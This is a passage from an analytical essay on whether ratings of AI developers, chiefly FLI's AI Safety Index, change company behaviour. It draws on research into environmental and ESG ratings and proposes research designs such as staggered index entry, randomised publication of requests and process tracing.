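Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, examined how several hundred firms reacted to environmental ratings from KLD, a prominent agency that advised socially responsible investors. Firms that had gone unrated for years got a rating in the early 2000s because KLD decided to cover more companies, not because they had asked for one or changed how they behaved.

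This let the researchers estimate how the newly rated firms would have changed without ratings, based on how firms that stayed unrated changed over the same years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newly rated firms cut their toxic emissions from 100 tonnes to 80 while unrated firms cut theirs from 100 to 90. Something other than the rating, such as a new regulation or cleaner machinery, presumably caused the 10-tonne cut at the unrated firms. The estimated effect of the rating is the additional 10 tonnes that the rated firms cut. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed at the same pace without the ratings.

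*Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) summarises the finding that newly rated firms with poor ratings cut their emissions more than firms with better ratings or none. US firms must report their toxic emissions to the government, so the evidence of improvement didn't come from the rater. There is no comparable figure that all AI developers must report.

Chatterji and Toffel expected the strongest response from poorly rated firms that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. Some ways to cut pollution were very cheap. Sharkey and Bromley mention an electrical equipment firm that reduced copper emissions by cutting its wire more accurately, lowering the margin of error from 10% to 7%. AI companies have similarly cheap options, such as putting an existing policy online, and most of the FLI requests they met were of this type. But some investors used KLD's environmental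 ratings to help choose shares, and there is little sign so far that investors use FLI's grades that way.

#### Companies that join an index at different times

FLI adds companies one or two at a time, so the same method could in principle work on a small scale. Alibaba Cloud got its first grade in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026, so Alibaba had a grade for half a year before Mistral did. If the grade had pushed Alibaba towards publishing a safety framework, Alibaba might have had one by June 2026, but neither company did.

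Seven months of evidence from two companies can't settle much, and Alibaba and Mistral work under very different laws. But a researcher could record what a company publishes before it joins an index, then follow it for several years alongside companies that join later. Companies leaving an index could be just as informative. FLI kept DeepSeek in the 2026 edition for one more round although its model was no longer in the leaderboard's top ten. If FLI drops DeepSeek and the company then discloses less, that would suggest the grading had mattered, unless DeepSeek had lost interest in building leading models.

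Companies without a grade may also react to the ratings, which makes it harder to compare them with graded companies. Sharkey and Bromley found that firms often cut pollution when more of their peers had ratings, and Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters* reports that peers' ratings could affect unrated firms too. Managers at those firms may expect to be rated later, or copy a competitor the rater has praised. Microsoft, which FLI doesn't grade, can read every recommendation FLI makes to Microsoft's competitors. If it improves as a result, comparing the graded companies with Microsoft will understate how much the ratings affected them.

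A study should also allow for the possibility that a rating did harm. In *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos looked at KLD's early ratings of corporate charity, which classed a company as generous if it gave away at least 1.5% of its pre-tax profits. Companies that got this label then cut their giving by about a quarter, from above 2% to about 1.5%, while the others didn't respond. Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers feared looking careless with shareholders' money. The gap between the two groups' giving had been steady for many years before the ratings began, which makes it less likely that the generous companies were just returning to their normal level.

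Anthropic weakened its pause commitment while it led FLI's ranking, which looks similar, but there is no evidence that its high grade embarrassed it.

#### Practices that nobody grades

Researchers could also compare practices within the same company. If ratings change what companies do, companies should improve more on the practices that raters grade than on the ones they don't. A change of leadership or a good financial year would affect both, so its effect would largely cancel out.

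Ungraded practices that outsiders can see are hard to find, because FLI designs its indicators around what companies disclose. One candidate is how long a company takes to publish its safety documentation after releasing a model, which anyone can work out from the two dates.

The effect of laws can be separated from the effect of ratings in the same way. If only the laws matter, companies should improve on what the laws require, whether or not a rater grades it. If the ratings matter, companies should also improve on things that raters grade and no law requires. None of the legal duties listed above requires human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on whether a model helps people cause serious harm, but FLI grades companies on them. In December 2025 it criticised Anthropic for not having run one in its latest round of tests, and in July 2026 it reported that none of the nine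 companies had run one for the flagship model it assessed. So there was no improvement on a costly practice that mainly the raters were asking for.

Zhu's collection of safety frameworks would allow a more detailed test. SaferAI's researchers quoted the passages behind each score they gave in 2025. Someone could match those passages to the commitments Zhu traced across versions, and check whether companies later strengthened the lowest-scoring passages more often than the rest. The test would measure changes in the documents rather than in the raters' next grades.

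Such a test would mostly be about whether criticism slowed the weakening of commitments, because Zhu found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed one. That figure is somewhat too high, since it counts a change that went in both directions as a weakening. The result could also depend largely on one company, because Anthropic made eight of the nineteen revisions that Zhu identified.

#### An experiment by the rater

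FLI could produce better evidence than anyone else by withholding some of its advice. Before each edition, it could write its usual requests to each company, publish a random half, and check a year later which requests from each half the company had met. Random choice would control for new laws, changes of leadership and differences between companies, because these would affect both halves alike.

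If companies would do one in six of the things FLI wants without a published request, and publishing one doubled the rate to one in three, a conventional statistical test would need about 200 requests to detect the difference reliably. FLI made 19 requests to individual companies in July 2025, so this would take ten or eleven editions at that rate. FLI would also have to stay silent about safety problems that it thinks companies should fix, which is a serious objection if it believes its advice works.

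#### Following a single decision

A researcher can also study a single decision by reconstructing who proposed a change, when, and with what arguments. Social scientists call this process tracing. It doesn't require many companies, because different explanations of the same decision predict different evidence. For example, a finished draft of Anthropic's whistleblowing policy from before July 2025 would suggest that FLI's request mattered little. An email showing that the employee who got the policy published had forwarded FLI's report to the lawyers would suggest that the request influenced the decision. Researchers outside Anthropic have neither document, but a court case or a former employee could one day provide similar evidence.

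Interviews can help show that a rating caused a change. Sharkey and Bromley describe a study in which sociologists interviewed administrators, employers and alumni about the *U.S. News* ranking of American law schools. The schools criticized the ranking at first. But prospective students and employers used it, so the schools started doing things that would raise their position, even where the benefit to students was less clear. Spending figures alone would hardly have explained why the schools did this.

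Interviews at AI companies would have weaknesses. Former staff may be bound by agreements like the one Meta has enforced against Sarah Wynn-Williams, and current staff have reasons to describe a decision as the company's own idea. People also tend to remember the argument that sounds best afterwards, so an interviewer would want at least one dated document to support each important claim.

### What the raters say about their own influence

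Max Tegmark, who heads FLI, has claimed that its survey is already affecting discussions inside the companies. He also told Axios that companies had at first shown little or no interest in taking part, and said of the higher turnout, "It shows that they care."

Tegmark may well know of such discussions, since FLI corresponds privately with the companies. But they are weak evidence that the Index changes what companies do. Staff have to discuss the survey to fill it in, particularly when lawyers must approve the answers, and a discussion can end with no change. Tegmark also has an interest in the Index appearing to work, and xAI's decision to stop answering doesn't fit his account very well. The claim would be much easier to check if he named one company, one decision and a date.

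Wan and colleagues, the Stanford-led team, make the more specific claim that companies prepared standardised reports and developed internal processes for the 2024 edition. The fourteen reports are public, so the first part is certain. The internal processes are harder to check, and some may not have lasted, since only seven companies sent a report the following year.

Zach Stein-Perlman's decision to stop maintaining AI Lab Watch isn't clear evidence against ratings, because he didn't say in his newsletter that he stopped because companies ignored him. That testimony would have been valuable, since a rater who had given up would have no reason to exaggerate the influence of scorecards. The newsletter's last post as of November 2025, from that June, argued that companies' reports on their safety tests mostly didn't support their claims. He may have concluded that scorecards don't change companies,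 or he may have found a better use for his time.
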